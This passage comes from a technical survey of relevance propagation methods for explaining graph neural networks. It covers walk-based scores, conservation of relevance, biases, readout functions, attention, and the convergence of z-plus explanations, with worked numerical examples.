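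GOAt, a method by Lu and colleagues, expands the output into the same products but divides them differently. It starts by dividing each product equally among its factors, so the feature, the connections and even the learned weights all get a share. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that each product is the GNN-GI score of a walk through individual neurons.

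At least when no ReLU switches, the scores of the walks that use a connection in a given layer also sum to the drop in output when that connection is deleted from that layer. Deleting the connection from node 3 to node 2 in only the first layer lowers the output from 9 to 5. This drop of 4 is the score of (3, 2, 2), the one walk that uses the connection there. Deleting it in only the second layer lowers the output by 3, the sum of the scores for (2, 3, 2) and (3, 3, 2). He, Rafiey and colleagues proved the corresponding result for networks without nonlinearities, where an edge's gradient in one layer equals the change in output when that edge is removed from that layer. With ReLU, the match is only approximate.

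### Masks and detached gradients

Schnake and colleagues rewrite the forward pass so that the ordinary gradient function of a deep learning library returns walk scores, instead of programming the rule directly. In the formulas below, V is the matrix of strengthened weights v_ab, and ⊙ and ⊘ denote entry-by-entry multiplication and division. Square brackets mark a detached quantity, which the program treats as a constant when differentiating.

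1. Choose a walk. For each layer, make a mask M that is 1 for the neurons of the node where the walk is after that layer, and 0 for all others.
2. Run the network forward, replacing each combine step with
   P = ZV
   Q = P ⊙ [ReLU(ZW) ⊘ P]
   H′ = M ⊙ Q + (1 − M) ⊙ [Q]
3. Differentiate the output with respect to the features of the walk's first node.
4. Multiply the derivatives by the features and add up the results. The sum is the walk's score.
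5. Repeat for the other walks.

Q has the same value as ReLU(ZW), because P cancels, so the prediction doesn't change. Its derivative does change. It is now the derivative of P times the constant ratio h_ib / S_ib, exactly as in the formula for c_ja. The mask then blocks every route except the one through the chosen node. (An inactive neuron can have P = 0, so a program needs a safeguard against dividing zero by zero.)

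For the walk (3, 2, 2) with γ = 0, the first layer's mask detaches the hidden values of nodes 1 and 3. Raising node 3's first feature by 1 then affects the output only through node 2's hidden value, which rises by 2. Multiplying the resulting derivative of 2 by the feature's value, also 2, gives 4. Without the mask, the derivative is 4 and the result is the full node score of 8. Removing a layer's mask always adds up the relevance of the walks through all nodes of that layer, and removing every mask gives ordinary LRP.

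A complete explanation needs one forward and one backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. Schnake and colleagues suggest shortcuts, such as scoring walks between groups of nodes first and refining only the most relevant, or abandoning a walk once its relevance falls below a threshold. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) offers ways to find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time.

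The rewriting also has to fit the architecture. According to the documentation of DIG, a graph network library that includes GNN-LRP, the method is "very model dependent" and users must know how to modify it.

### Other architectures

In a graph isomorphism network, ordinary LRP first passes relevance down through node i's small combining network to the aggregated features Z_ia. Node j then receives the usual share of that relevance, λ_ij · h_ja / Z_ia. The combining network never mixes nodes, so its extra layers don't lengthen the walk.

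A spectral network uses several graph matrices Λˢ, each with its own weights wˢ. The numerator becomes a sum over these matrices,

Σ_s h_ja · (λˢ_ij · wˢ_ab + γ · max(0, λˢ_ij · wˢ_ab))

and the denominator is the sum of such numerators over all nodes j and features a. One step of a walk therefore combines all the matrices. In Schnake and colleagues' experiments they were the identity, half the adjacency matrix and a quarter of its square, with self-connections included. The square links nodes that are two edges apart, so a single step can jump over a node, and the walk doesn't show which one.

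### Random graphs and infection paths

Schnake and colleagues first examined their graph isomorphism network for distinguishing two kinds of randomly grown 20-node graphs. In one kind, each new node attaches to one existing node and is more likely to attach to a node with many connections. In the other, new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes with few connections, and every fifth new node attaches to two nodes instead of one.

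For a graph of the first kind, the walks that passed through or stayed at the highly connected node contributed most to the prediction. Walks along poorly connected nodes had no effect or counted slightly against it. Node scores also highlighted the important region, but they could not separate a node's own contribution from its joint contribution with its neighbours.

He, Rafiey and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which the correct explanation is a path. They generated random directed graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and trained a four-layer network to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The network made no errors on the test graph. For nodes with a single shortest infection path of at most four steps, they searched for the highest-scoring walk, using gradients that amount to LRP-0. This walk matched the true path in 99.07% of cases, compared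 with 91.12% for an approximate search that averages over each node's neurons.

This is the clearest evidence that walks can recover information that node scores leave out. A node score could identify the infected person at the start of the path, but not the people in between. But the task favours walks, since the label is by definition the length of a path.

### Negation and actors' names

Schnake and colleagues' sentiment classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each sentence is a graph whose edges are grammatical links between words. The network is about 77% accurate. It has two graph layers according to the article and three according to the supplement. Schnake and colleagues explained the difference between the network's positive and negative scores, using γ = 3.

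In one sentence with mixed sentiment, the walks through "the best movies" had positive relevance and those through "boring pictures" had negative relevance. A bag-of-words model, which has no graph layers and so can't combine neighbouring words, counted "like" as positive evidence even though the preceding word was "didn't". The graph network did not make this mistake, and its walks showed that it scored the words in combination.

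Walks also helped explain errors. The network misclassified a sarcastic sentence as positive because short walks, such as the one through "more entertained", dominated, and no relevant walk was long enough to connect the words that made it sarcastic. In another sentence, the network treated the name Hugh Grant as positive evidence and Sandra Bullock as negative. When Schnake and colleagues averaged walk scores over the dataset, the three most positive single words were "solidly", "wonderfully" and the name "lewis".

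The negation example shows the value of walks more clearly than the actors' names do. A bias towards an actor's name would probably have shown up in ordinary node scores too, because a name's node score is the sum of the relevance of the walks that start there. In "didn't like", the node score for "like" would mix the word's own sentiment with the effect of "didn't".

### Bond order and dipoles

The experiments on molecules used SchNet, a graph network that predicts molecular properties from atom types and the distances between atoms. It was trained on 110,000 small molecules. SchNet's structure rules out the gamma rule, so the relevance scores were computed with LRP-0 and are identical to those of GNN-GI.

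Energy here is defined so that molecules that are hard to break apart have high values. In paracetamol, most of the relevance lay on walks that stayed at one atom or crossed a single edge. The aromatic ring and the double bonds contributed strongly to the energy, while regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Over 1,000 molecules, the average contribution rose from single to double to triple bonds, consistent with the fact that higher-order bonds take more energy to break.

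SchNet receives no bond types, and Schnake and colleagues conclude that it inferred them from the data. Bond lengths may have made this easy, because a double bond is shorter than a single bond between the same two atoms. Either way, the walks gave scores to bonds that had no type features, which is a clear advantage over methods that can only score edges through such features.

They also explained predictions of the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. SchNet outputs the length of a vector, and taking a length is nonlinear, so they explained the vector's component along its predicted direction instead. The contributions changed gradually from one end of the molecule to the other, in line with its positive and negative poles. When they sorted the walks by number of edges, the one-edge walks showed the poles most clearly, and the three-edge walks seemed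 to dampen them.

### An image classifier as a graph network

Schnake and colleagues treated VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, as a graph network on a grid of image positions and looked at its last three blocks of layers. To keep the number of walks manageable, they recorded only where each walk entered and left a block. They also scored many walks at once by choosing positions far enough apart that their inputs didn't overlap, which reduced the work to 49 backward passes per block.

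In a picture of a teapot, relevance in block 3 followed local edges. The walks converged on the handle, spout and knob in block 4, and on the centre of the teapot in block 5. In a picture of an arm holding a dumbbell, blocks 3 and 4 handled the arm and the dumbbell separately, and the walks from both converged near the wrist in block 5. Earlier work had found that networks recognise dumbbells partly by the arm. The walks suggest where in the network the two are combined, while a pixel heatmap could show only that both mattered.

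These are only two pictures, and interpreting them relies on looking at arrows. But they do show that walks can be useful even when the graph is not a meaningful input. The grid is the same for every photograph, so the walks here show how the network moves information, not what is special about its graph. Scoring walks can therefore be justified without arguing that Λ is the true input.

### When a single walk is too detailed

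Later users have often found individual walks hard to interpret. In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) applied GNN-LRP to networks that predict the energy of liquids, with each molecule simplified to a single bead. In the preprint, *Peering inside the black box* (2024), they describe a single walk as too abstract to match a physical quantity, so they added up the walks that involve the same two or three beads.

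In two different network architectures, the totals for three beads were close to zero in methane but substantial in water. This is consistent with the known chemistry, since water molecules form hydrogen bonds with several neighbours at once. A simpler model that allowed only interactions between pairs also supports this result, since it reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles between water molecules.

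## When is relevance conserved?

Schwarzenberg and colleagues held the graph matrix Λ fixed because they expected conservation to be hard to achieve if Λ also received relevance. GNN-LRP treats Λ as the input and still conserves relevance when the network has no biases, so conservation doesn't always require fixing Λ. Whether it does depends on how often the features and the matrix enter the output.

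### Counting the factors

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the features doubles the output. In the three-node example it goes from 9 to 18. Doubling all the entries of Λ has a larger effect, because the network multiplies by Λ once in every layer. With two layers, the output goes from 9 to 36. For T graph layers and any positive number s,

f(Λ, sH₀) = s · f(Λ, H₀)

f(sΛ, H₀) = sᵀ · f(Λ, H₀)

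where T in the second line is an exponent. The output therefore has degree 1 in the features and degree T in Λ. Schnake and colleagues use the second equation in their proof of Proposition 1.

The degree determines what gradient × input adds up to. Suppose f(sx) = sᵈ · f(x) for every positive s. Differentiating both sides with respect to s and then setting s = 1 gives

Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = d · f(x)

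which is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The features therefore receive the output once and Λ receives it T times, so the total is T + 1 times the output. In the example, that is 9 for the features and 18 for Λ, or 27 altogether. The 18 divides as follows:

| Entry of Λ | First layer | Second layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| λ₁₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| λ₂₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
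| λ₂₂ | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| λ₂₃ | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| λ₃₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| λ₃₃ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Each layer's column adds up to 9. He, Rafiey and colleagues proved that this always happens in linear networks. It also happens in ReLU networks without biases, although they write that it no longer holds once there are nonlinearities. The output is homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer's own copy of Λ, so Euler's theorem gives the same sum. With ReLU, however, the scores can differ from the effect of deleting connections. In the first layer, the connections from nodes 1 and 3 to node 2 have scores of 2 and 4, but cutting both lowers the output by 5 rather than 6, because ReLU turns node 2's new hidden value of −1 into 0.

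The factor T + 1 depends on what counts as an entry of Λ. Of the total of 18 in the table, 8 belongs to the two actual edges and 10 to self-connections. Some networks, such as GraphSAGE, apply separate weights to a node's own features instead of using self-connections, so their outputs mix terms with different numbers of entries of Λ and have no single degree.

Normalisation changes the result more drastically. Suppose the input is the adjacency matrix with self-connections, before the normalisation of Kipf and Welling. Doubling all its entries also doubles all the node degrees, so the normalised matrix Λ and the output stay the same. The output is homogeneous of degree 0 in this matrix, and gradient × input adds up to 0 over its entries.

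### Three ways to restore the total

One fix is to hold Λ constant, which leaves only the 9 assigned to the features. Another is to expand the output to order T in Λ, as GNN-LRP does in its simplest form, and give a single score to each product of entries, which corresponds to a walk. An entry's gradient × input score counts a walk once for every time the walk uses that entry. For example, λ₂₃ gets 7, the sum of the scores 4, −1 and 4 for the walks (3, 2, 2), (2, 3, 2) and (3, 3, 2). Scoring each walk directly counts it only once, and the seven walk scores add up to 9.

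The remaining fix is to split the relevance of every product between its factors. One way is to work layer by layer, leaving half of the relevance on the connections and passing the other half down to the activations. In the example, the second layer's connections keep 9/2, the first layer's keep 9/4, and the features get the remaining 9/4. Another way is to multiply everything out first and then split each product's relevance equally among its factors. Each product in the example has one feature and two entries of Λ, so the features get 3 and the connections get 6.

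| Scheme | Features | Entries of Λ | Walks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input on both | 9 | 18 | – | 27 |
| Λ fixed | 9 | – | – | 9 |
| Expansion to order T | – | – | 9 | 9 |
| Halving in each layer | 2.25 | 6.75 | – | 9 |
| Equal split of each product | 3 | 6 | – | 9 |

Splitting relevance between the adjacency matrix and the features conserves the total, but the features' share depends on the number of layers and not on the data. With ten layers, halving the relevance at each layer leaves the features less than 0.1% of the output, while splitting it equally among the features and the ten uses of the adjacency matrix leaves them 1/11.

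Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) use the equal split in *GOAt*, with some changes. They argue that all the factors in a product are equally essential because the product becomes zero if any of them is missing. Their factors include features, connections and, for each ReLU, the ratio of the neuron's value after ReLU to its value before. This ratio is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The learned weights are constants and get no share, although He, Rafiey and colleagues count them as factors when they restate the method.

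In the example, each product has four factors: one feature, two connections and one ratio. The features therefore get 9/4 directly, the connections 9/2 and the ratios 9/4. (The match with halving is a coincidence, since with three layers the features' direct share would be 1/6 here and 1/8 with halving.) Each ratio then passes on its share, in equal parts, to features and connections that may have affected it.

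Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is an approximation. The equal split also assumes that each factor could be absent while the others stay the same, but a ReLU ratio depends entirely on the features and connections below it. Lu and colleagues justify the assumption only for graphs with many nodes, although they say the method works on smaller ones.

In their experiments they score only edges. They treat the features as constants, like the weights, so they attribute the whole output to the edges. Schwarzenberg and colleagues do the reverse, treating the graph as part of the model and scoring the features.

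Gradient × input therefore conserves the total if every product contains exactly one factor that counts as an input. The features meet this condition, and so do the entries of Λ in any single layer if everything else is held fixed, but the features and Λ together do not meet it. The networks of Baldassarre and Azizpour add edge features to node features instead of multiplying them, so no product contains both, and both can receive scores without breaking conservation.

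The claim that the adjacency matrix Λ must be part of the model is correct for first-order scores on nodes, but not for walks, split products or edge features that enter by addition. With first-order scores, if the nodes receive their full contributions, those already add up to the output, so no relevance is left for Λ.

### Biases

Holding Λ fixed does not guarantee conservation in a network with biases. Baldassarre and Azizpour acknowledge that conservation "does not hold in full" in their networks. Some of the relevance goes to the biases, which are internal parameters and mean nothing to a user.

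How much goes there depends on whether the bias appears in the denominator of the propagation rule. If it does, the bias counts as one more contribution and keeps its own share. If it does not, the other inputs divide that share among themselves. To see the difference, add the same bias to all three hidden neurons of the three-node example and apply LRP-0:

| Bias | Output | In the denominator? | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Sum |
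|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Yes | 4 | −3 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | No | 6.40 | −4.53 | 10.13 | 12 |
| −1/2 | 7.5 | Yes | 4 | −3 | 8 | 9 |
| −1/2 | 7.5 | No | 2.80 | −2.23 | 6.93 | 7.5 |

If the denominator includes the bias, the node scores are the same as in the network without biases, and they add up to the output minus what the biases contributed. Leaving the bias out makes the scores add up to the full output, but only because the rule rescales the features' contributions. If the biases contributed 3 to an output of 12, a user can't tell this from the sum of the scores.

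Leaving the bias out of the denominator can also give the shares the wrong signs or make them undefined. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 2 and −3 and has a bias of 2, so its value is 1. The contributions alone add up to −1, and dividing by −1 gives shares of −2 and 3, both with the wrong sign. If the contributions were 2 and −2, the denominator would be zero.

This can't happen to an active neuron whose bias is zero or negative, because its contributions must add up to more than zero. Schnake and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator, and in their networks for random graphs they force every bias to be non-positive. They do this by computing each bias b from a free parameter b₀ that they train instead:

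b = −½ · log(1 + exp(−2b₀))

The result is negative for every b₀. The constraint's stated purpose is to avoid "unexplainable factors". It makes the rule safe, but negative biases still change the output, as the last two rows of the table show. The constraint also has to be in place during training. Schnake and colleagues used a ready-made VGG-16 for their image experiments and did not change its biases.

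In a graph network, the effect of a bias also depends on the graph. In the example, a bias of 1 adds 3 to the output because node 2 sums over three hidden neurons, each of which includes the bias. For a node with nine neighbours and a self-connection, the same bias would add 10. When a network sums over neighbours, the part of the output that can't be attributed to the features therefore tends to be larger for nodes with more neighbours.

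GOAt deals with this by expanding the bias terms too. A bias in the first layer reaches the output through connections in later layers, so those connections can receive its contribution. Lu and colleagues also subtract what the network would produce with no features and no connections. Their scores should therefore add up to the difference from that baseline. In the example, nothing reaches node 2 without connections, so the baseline is 0 and all 12 would be assigned, including the 3 from the biases. This is reasonable for explaining the graph's effect on the output, since the biases reach node 2 along its connections.

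### Sum, mean and maximum

A readout over all nodes causes no trouble for the total. The final values in the three-node example are 6, 9 and 8. Summing, averaging and taking the maximum all have degree 1 in these values, so each allows an exact division:

| Readout | Output | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 23 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Mean | 7.67 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Maximum | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

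The row for the maximum is exact but not very informative. Node 3 gets no relevance, although the output would still have been 8 without node 2's value. If node 3's value rose slightly above 9, it would get all the relevance. Checking conservation can't reveal this problem because the sum is correct in both cases.

Models often take the maximum separately for each feature, as in the sentence classifier of Schwarzenberg and colleagues. Different words can then have the largest value for different features, which spreads the relevance somewhat, but within each feature only the word with the largest value receives any.

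For the same reason, every explanation method identified only one of two sick neighbours in Baldassarre and Azizpour's toy epidemic. When the network summed over neighbours instead, the explanations included both. However, the summing network gave the wrong answer for an immune person surrounded by sick people, because many small contributions added up. For predicting solubility the order was reversed, and the maximum performed much worse than the sum or the mean. Choosing a readout only because it is easy to explain would therefore be unwise.

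The paper discusses two ways of treating a maximum in the backward pass. One comes from earlier work on LRP and replaces the maximum with an Lₚ-norm, (Σ h_iᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches the maximum as p grows. Applying gradient × input to the norm gives node i the fraction h_iᵖ / Σ h_jᵖ of the relevance. With p = 2, the relevance of 9 in the example splits into about 1.79, 4.03 and 3.18.

However, relevance can leak to unimportant nodes if there are many of them. Suppose two nodes have the value 9 and a hundred others have the value 3. With p = 2, the hundred together get 900/1062 of the relevance, or about 85%. A larger p reduces the leak but brings back the winner-takes-all behaviour between close values.

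Baldassarre and Azizpour themselves suggest checking, for each input to the maximum, whether the prediction would be similar if that input had been chosen, and giving relevance only to the inputs that pass. In the example, node 3, whose value is 8, would probably pass, and node 1, whose value is 6, might not. This avoids the leak, since a node with the value 3 fails however many such nodes there are. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and each candidate needs its own check. Baldassarre and Azizpour report no test of this idea.

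### Graphs that the network builds itself

So far, Λ has come with the data, but some networks compute it from the node features. An important task in particle physics is to use the traces left in a detector to work out which particles a collision produced. *MLPF* (2021) presents a graph network for this task whose adjacency matrix is a trainable function of the detector readings. *Explaining machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction* (Mokhtar, Kansal and colleagues, 2021) applies LRP to this network.

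The nodes are the tracks of charged particles and the clusters of energy in the detector, up to about 5,000 per collision. The network gives each node a position in a learned space and connects it to the 16 nearest nodes in that space. Nodes then pass information along these connections.

In the backward pass, Mokhtar and colleagues treat the finished graph as fixed weights and apply the usual rule for the aggregate step, which conserves relevance.

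They ran LRP on simulated test collisions for about two days on one GPU. On average, the network relied more on neighbouring nodes when it correctly identified charged hadrons than when it identified neutral ones. They suspect this is because a charged hadron may leave several tracks. As one would expect, the electric charge of a track was also much more relevant for charged hadrons.

The scores describe how the network used its graph, but not how it built it. Mokhtar and colleagues note that only the 16 nearest neighbours can have non-zero scores. An input gets no relevance for helping to determine which nodes become neighbours. The angles of a track might do this, so a low score for an angle would be weak evidence that the network hardly needs it.

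Differentiating through the choice of neighbours would not help, because a small change in position usually leaves the same 16 nodes nearest, which makes the derivative zero. A slightly larger change can swap one neighbour for another. To measure this effect, one would have to change the readings and let the network rebuild its graph.

### Gates in networks that change over time

The same device appears in DGExplainer, a method for graphs that change over time, by Xie, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation*. Their network applies a graph convolutional network to each snapshot of the graph. It then feeds each node's result into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps a running memory. The memory h_t at time t is

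h_t = (1 − z) · h_{t−1} + z · n

where n is a proposed new value and z is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. Suppose the old memory is 0.4, the proposal is 0.8 and the gate is 0.75. The new memory is then 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7.

Xie and colleagues treat the gate as a constant. A relevance of 0.7 therefore divides into 0.1 for the old memory and 0.6 for the proposal, which conserves the total. But this doesn't explain why the gate was 0.75. If the current snapshot had lowered the gate to 0.25, the new memory would have been 0.5, and the old memory would have supplied more than half of it.

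They justify this by stating that the gates receive information only from the previous memory, so the gates' contribution can be merged with the memory's. Their equations contradict this, because each gate also depends on the current snapshot. When an event in the current snapshot matters mainly by opening or closing a gate, DGExplainer will miss that part of its effect.

DGExplainer also loses relevance in other places. The biases in the proposal n absorb some of it, and the epsilon rule that the method uses absorbs a little more. Xie and colleagues then replace every feature's relevance with its absolute value before adding up the scores for a node. In the three-node example, this would turn 4, −3 and 8 into 4, 3 and 8, which add up to 15. The resulting scores can rank nodes but aren't shares of the output.

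(As printed, one of their formulas adds the sum of a whole list of relevances to every entry of the previous memory. Read literally, this would count the same relevance many times. It is probably a slip in the notation, but anyone programming the method should check it.)

### Attention

In a graph attention network, the entries of Λ are attention weights, which the network computes from the nodes' features. Suppose a node takes a weighted average of two neighbours with the values 1 and 3. The network multiplies each value by about 0.55 to get a score. Softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then gives the weights 1/4 and 3/4. The output is 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 3 = 2.5.

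| Treatment of the weights | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held constant | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Included in gradient × input | 0.04 | 2.87 | 2.91 |

If the weights are held constant, the relevance shares are the two terms of the weighted average, so they add up to the output. If the weights are differentiated too, the shares add up to 2.91. Euler's theorem then no longer guarantees that the total equals the output, because softmax is not homogeneous of any degree.

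Holding the weights constant restores the total, but the first neighbour's score is then partly misleading. The score is positive, yet removing that neighbour would raise the output from 2.5 to 3, because all the attention would go to the second neighbour. The score includes the value the first neighbour contributes but not the effect of drawing attention away from the second neighbour's larger value.

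An ordinary mean has the same problem in a milder form. The mean of 1 and 3 is 2. LRP gives the 1 a share of 0.5, but removing it raises the mean to 3. LRP treats the divisor as a constant, even though it depends on the number of neighbours, and does the same with the degrees in Kipf and Welling's normalisation.

Occasionally, holding a factor constant leaves nothing out of the explanation. Schnake and colleagues explained the length of a molecule's dipole moment vector by holding its direction constant. A small change in a unit vector is at right angles to the vector, so the change in direction has no first-order effect on the length. Attention weights lack this property, so holding them constant can leave out a first-order effect.

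Researchers have studied this question most closely in transformers, the networks behind large language models. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed that gradient × input fails to conserve relevance in attention, where every word can attend to every other, and in layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values leaves the result of layer normalisation almost unchanged, so its degree is close to 0 and nearly all the relevance disappears, as with the normalised adjacency matrix. They restored conservation in both parts by holding the attention weights and the standard deviation constant, and found that the explanations improved.

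*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also explains the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value, and sends the weight's half back through softmax to the features that produced the weight. In tests on language and vision models, its explanations were more faithful than explanations that treated the attention weights as constant.

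This is the halving scheme again, but it does less harm here. When the graph comes from outside the network, the half of the relevance that goes to Λ stays there, and the features' share shrinks with every layer. Attention weights are computed from the features, so their half can continue down to the same inputs. Some of it may not reach them, however, because softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when every score is zero. That part of each weight, like a bias, can't be attributed to any input.

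## Should relevance be signed or only positive?

LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all conserve relevance in the three-node example, so we can't use conservation to choose among them. Their scores differ most for node 2, which gets −3 under LRP-0 and 0 under z-plus.

Node 2's features lower the output. Setting them to zero changes the hidden values to 2, 6 and 4 and raises the output from 9 to 12. The node's LRP-0 score of −3 matches this change. Its z-plus score is 0, the same as for a node with no effect.

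### Relevance as a probability

Z-plus still has advantages. Its denominator contains only positive contributions, so near-cancellation can't make it tiny, and no input can receive more relevance than the output has. The map uses only one colour, which makes it easy to read.

Its scores can also be interpreted in terms of probability. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapted excitation backpropagation from image classifiers to graph networks. In this method, a random path starts at the class to explain and moves down from each neuron to one of the neurons that feed it, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the positive contributions. A node's score is proportional to the probability that the path ends at that node's features.

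These probabilities are the z-plus shares. In the example, the path first moves to the hidden neurons of nodes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9. It ends at the features of nodes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 8/27, 0 and 19/27. Multiplying these final probabilities by the output of 9 gives the z-plus scores, 8/3, 0 and 19/3. A walk's z-plus score is likewise its probability times the output. The walks (3, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 2) have probabilities 10/27 and 9/27, which add up to node 3's 19/27.

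This is the probability of a path through the network, not the probability that a node caused the prediction. Since probabilities can't be negative, this interpretation can't represent evidence against the output.

### The price of negative scores

Samek and colleagues say that the sign of a relevance score should be meaningful. If a classifier separates urban scenes from all others, for example, buildings should get positive scores and trees negative ones. But they warn that some negative scores are spurious. LRP-0 can produce these because its reference point is an input of zero, which is usually far from the actual input.

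Schnake and colleagues saw this kind of noise in their randomly grown graphs. With γ = 0, several regions received excessive relevance, some positive and some negative. A positive γ made the explanation more selective while keeping the signs. The noise was worse in the much deeper VGG-16. This remedy was not available for SchNet, which lacks the sequences of ReLU, dense layer and ReLU for which they use γ.

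The alpha-beta rule lets users adjust the balance of positive and negative relevance directly, but it was unstable in Baldassarre and Azizpour's experiments because of the many zeros, some of which came from a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They used the epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, which keeps the signs but barely reduces noise.

Z-plus has its own problem when the output is negative. If an output neuron receives contributions of 2 and −5, its value is −3, and z-plus assigns the whole −3 to the input that contributed 2, even though that input raised the output. Schwarzenberg and colleagues avoid this by clamping the final layer, but then no feature in that layer can count against a class, and they leave negative evidence to future work. Clamping also can't be used to predict a quantity that is naturally negative, such as the logarithm of a low solubility.

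### How positive maps can lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) raise a more serious objection in *When Explanations Lie*. They argue that in a deep network, z-plus maps hardly depend on the later layers or on the class being explained.

Write r_l for the list of relevances in layer l. One z-plus step multiplies this list by a matrix, and several steps multiply it by a product of matrices:

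r_l = Z_l · r_{l+1}

r_0 = Z_0 · Z_1 · … · Z_{n−1} · r_n

Column b of each matrix holds the shares z_ab⁺ / P_b into which neuron b divides its relevance. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so each column of a product Z_0 · Z_1 is a weighted average of the columns of Z_0. These averages differ less from one another than the columns of Z_0 do, so the columns become more alike with every layer.

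In the limit, all columns equal a single list c, so the product has rank one. Multiplying it by r_n gives c times the total relevance. Explaining a different class changes the total but not the pattern. Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, which hides the change in the total too.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for non-negative matrices that settle down to a limit, as long as the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. (For z-plus, two columns are orthogonal when no lower neuron receives relevance from both upper neurons.)

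A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the two neurons below it, and the second receives 1 and 3. We start with one unit of relevance at one of the two top neurons and follow it down. The middle columns show how much the first input's score depends on which top neuron we chose:

| Rule | Difference after 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers | Input scores after 10 layers, starting at the first neuron |
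|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 9.31 | 17.6 and −16.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 2.6 and −1.6 |
| Z-plus | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 1 and 0 |

After ten layers, z-plus gives nearly the same explanation for both top neurons. LRP-0 gives them different explanations, but it turns one unit of relevance into scores of 17.6 and −16.6. Negative shares preserve the difference between outputs but also amplify noise. The gamma rule is a compromise between z-plus and LRP-0.

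### Testing with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this kind of failure. The tester replaces learned weights with random ones, in one layer or in progressively more layers, and compares the new explanation with the original. If the explanation barely changes, it can't contain much information about what those layers learned.

Sixt and colleagues applied the test to image classifiers, randomizing the weights layer by layer from the last layer. The z-plus maps stayed almost the same even after several convolutional layers had been randomized. In another test, they left the network unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity between the two maps (1 means identical) was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

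They also measured the convergence by sending two random relevance vectors backward through the network and computing the cosine of the angle between the results. In a network of only six layers, the median cosine for z-plus was above 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule with its usual setting, α = 2 and β = 1 in the later notation, also converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier. LRP-0 did not converge. They did not test the gamma rule.

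### Are graph networks affected?

Graph networks often have only two or three graph layers, but in each one z-plus multiplies by non-negative shares twice, once for Λ and once for the learned weights. So far, judgements of how much this matters rest largely on reasoning rather than experiments. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) includes randomisation tests on a graph-based weather model, but it tests integrated gradients and input × gradient, which the theorem does not cover.

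The aggregate step mixes relevance between nodes. Suppose all activations on the three-node path are equal, and we ignore the learned weights. After two layers, node 1 gets 5/12 of the relevance if we explain node 1 and 1/6 if we explain node 3. After ten layers, these two shares differ by less than 0.001. Whichever node we explain, the shares of the three nodes approach 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which are proportional to their degrees. LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all use the same shares in this step, so switching between these rules does not change the mixing.

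Two layers are far too few for explanations to become alike in most graphs. Nodes more than two edges apart have no neighbour in common, so their columns in a single layer are orthogonal, which the theorem excludes. In a large graph, the explanations of such nodes would need many layers to become alike.

The combine step is more worrying. It mixes the features within each node, which Pope and colleagues compare to a one-by-one convolution in an image network. Sixt and colleagues note that z-plus still converges in such convolutions, but separately at each location. A few layers may be enough for this to happen. For random 128 × 128 matrices with normally distributed entries and the negative ones set to zero, the expected cosine between two columns is about 0.32 for one matrix and 0.97 for a product of two. Trained weights may behave differently, but having few layers gives little protection.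 A graph isomorphism network is more exposed to this convergence because each layer contains several weight matrices.

If this reasoning is right, z-plus should fail only partly in a typical graph classifier. The class would still affect how much relevance each node's final row receives, but it would have little effect on how that relevance divides among the features and neighbours below.

Pope and colleagues' results are consistent with a partial failure. They trained networks with three graph layers on five two-class problems, two about scenes and three about molecules. For each graph, they explained both classes and measured the share of highlighted nodes that were highlighted for only one class. With excitation backpropagation, this share averaged between 30% and 68%, so the maps clearly depended on the class.

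A contrastive version subtracts evidence for the opposite outcome in the final layer and uses only positive shares in the layers below. This raised the figures to between 73% and 97%. The measure is too crude for detecting convergence. Plain gradients don't converge, but they scored below 1% because their maps highlighted most nodes for both classes.

### How strong is the objection?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check but argue against using it to rank methods. One reason is that the usual similarity score depends on how two maps vary together, so two maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible result.

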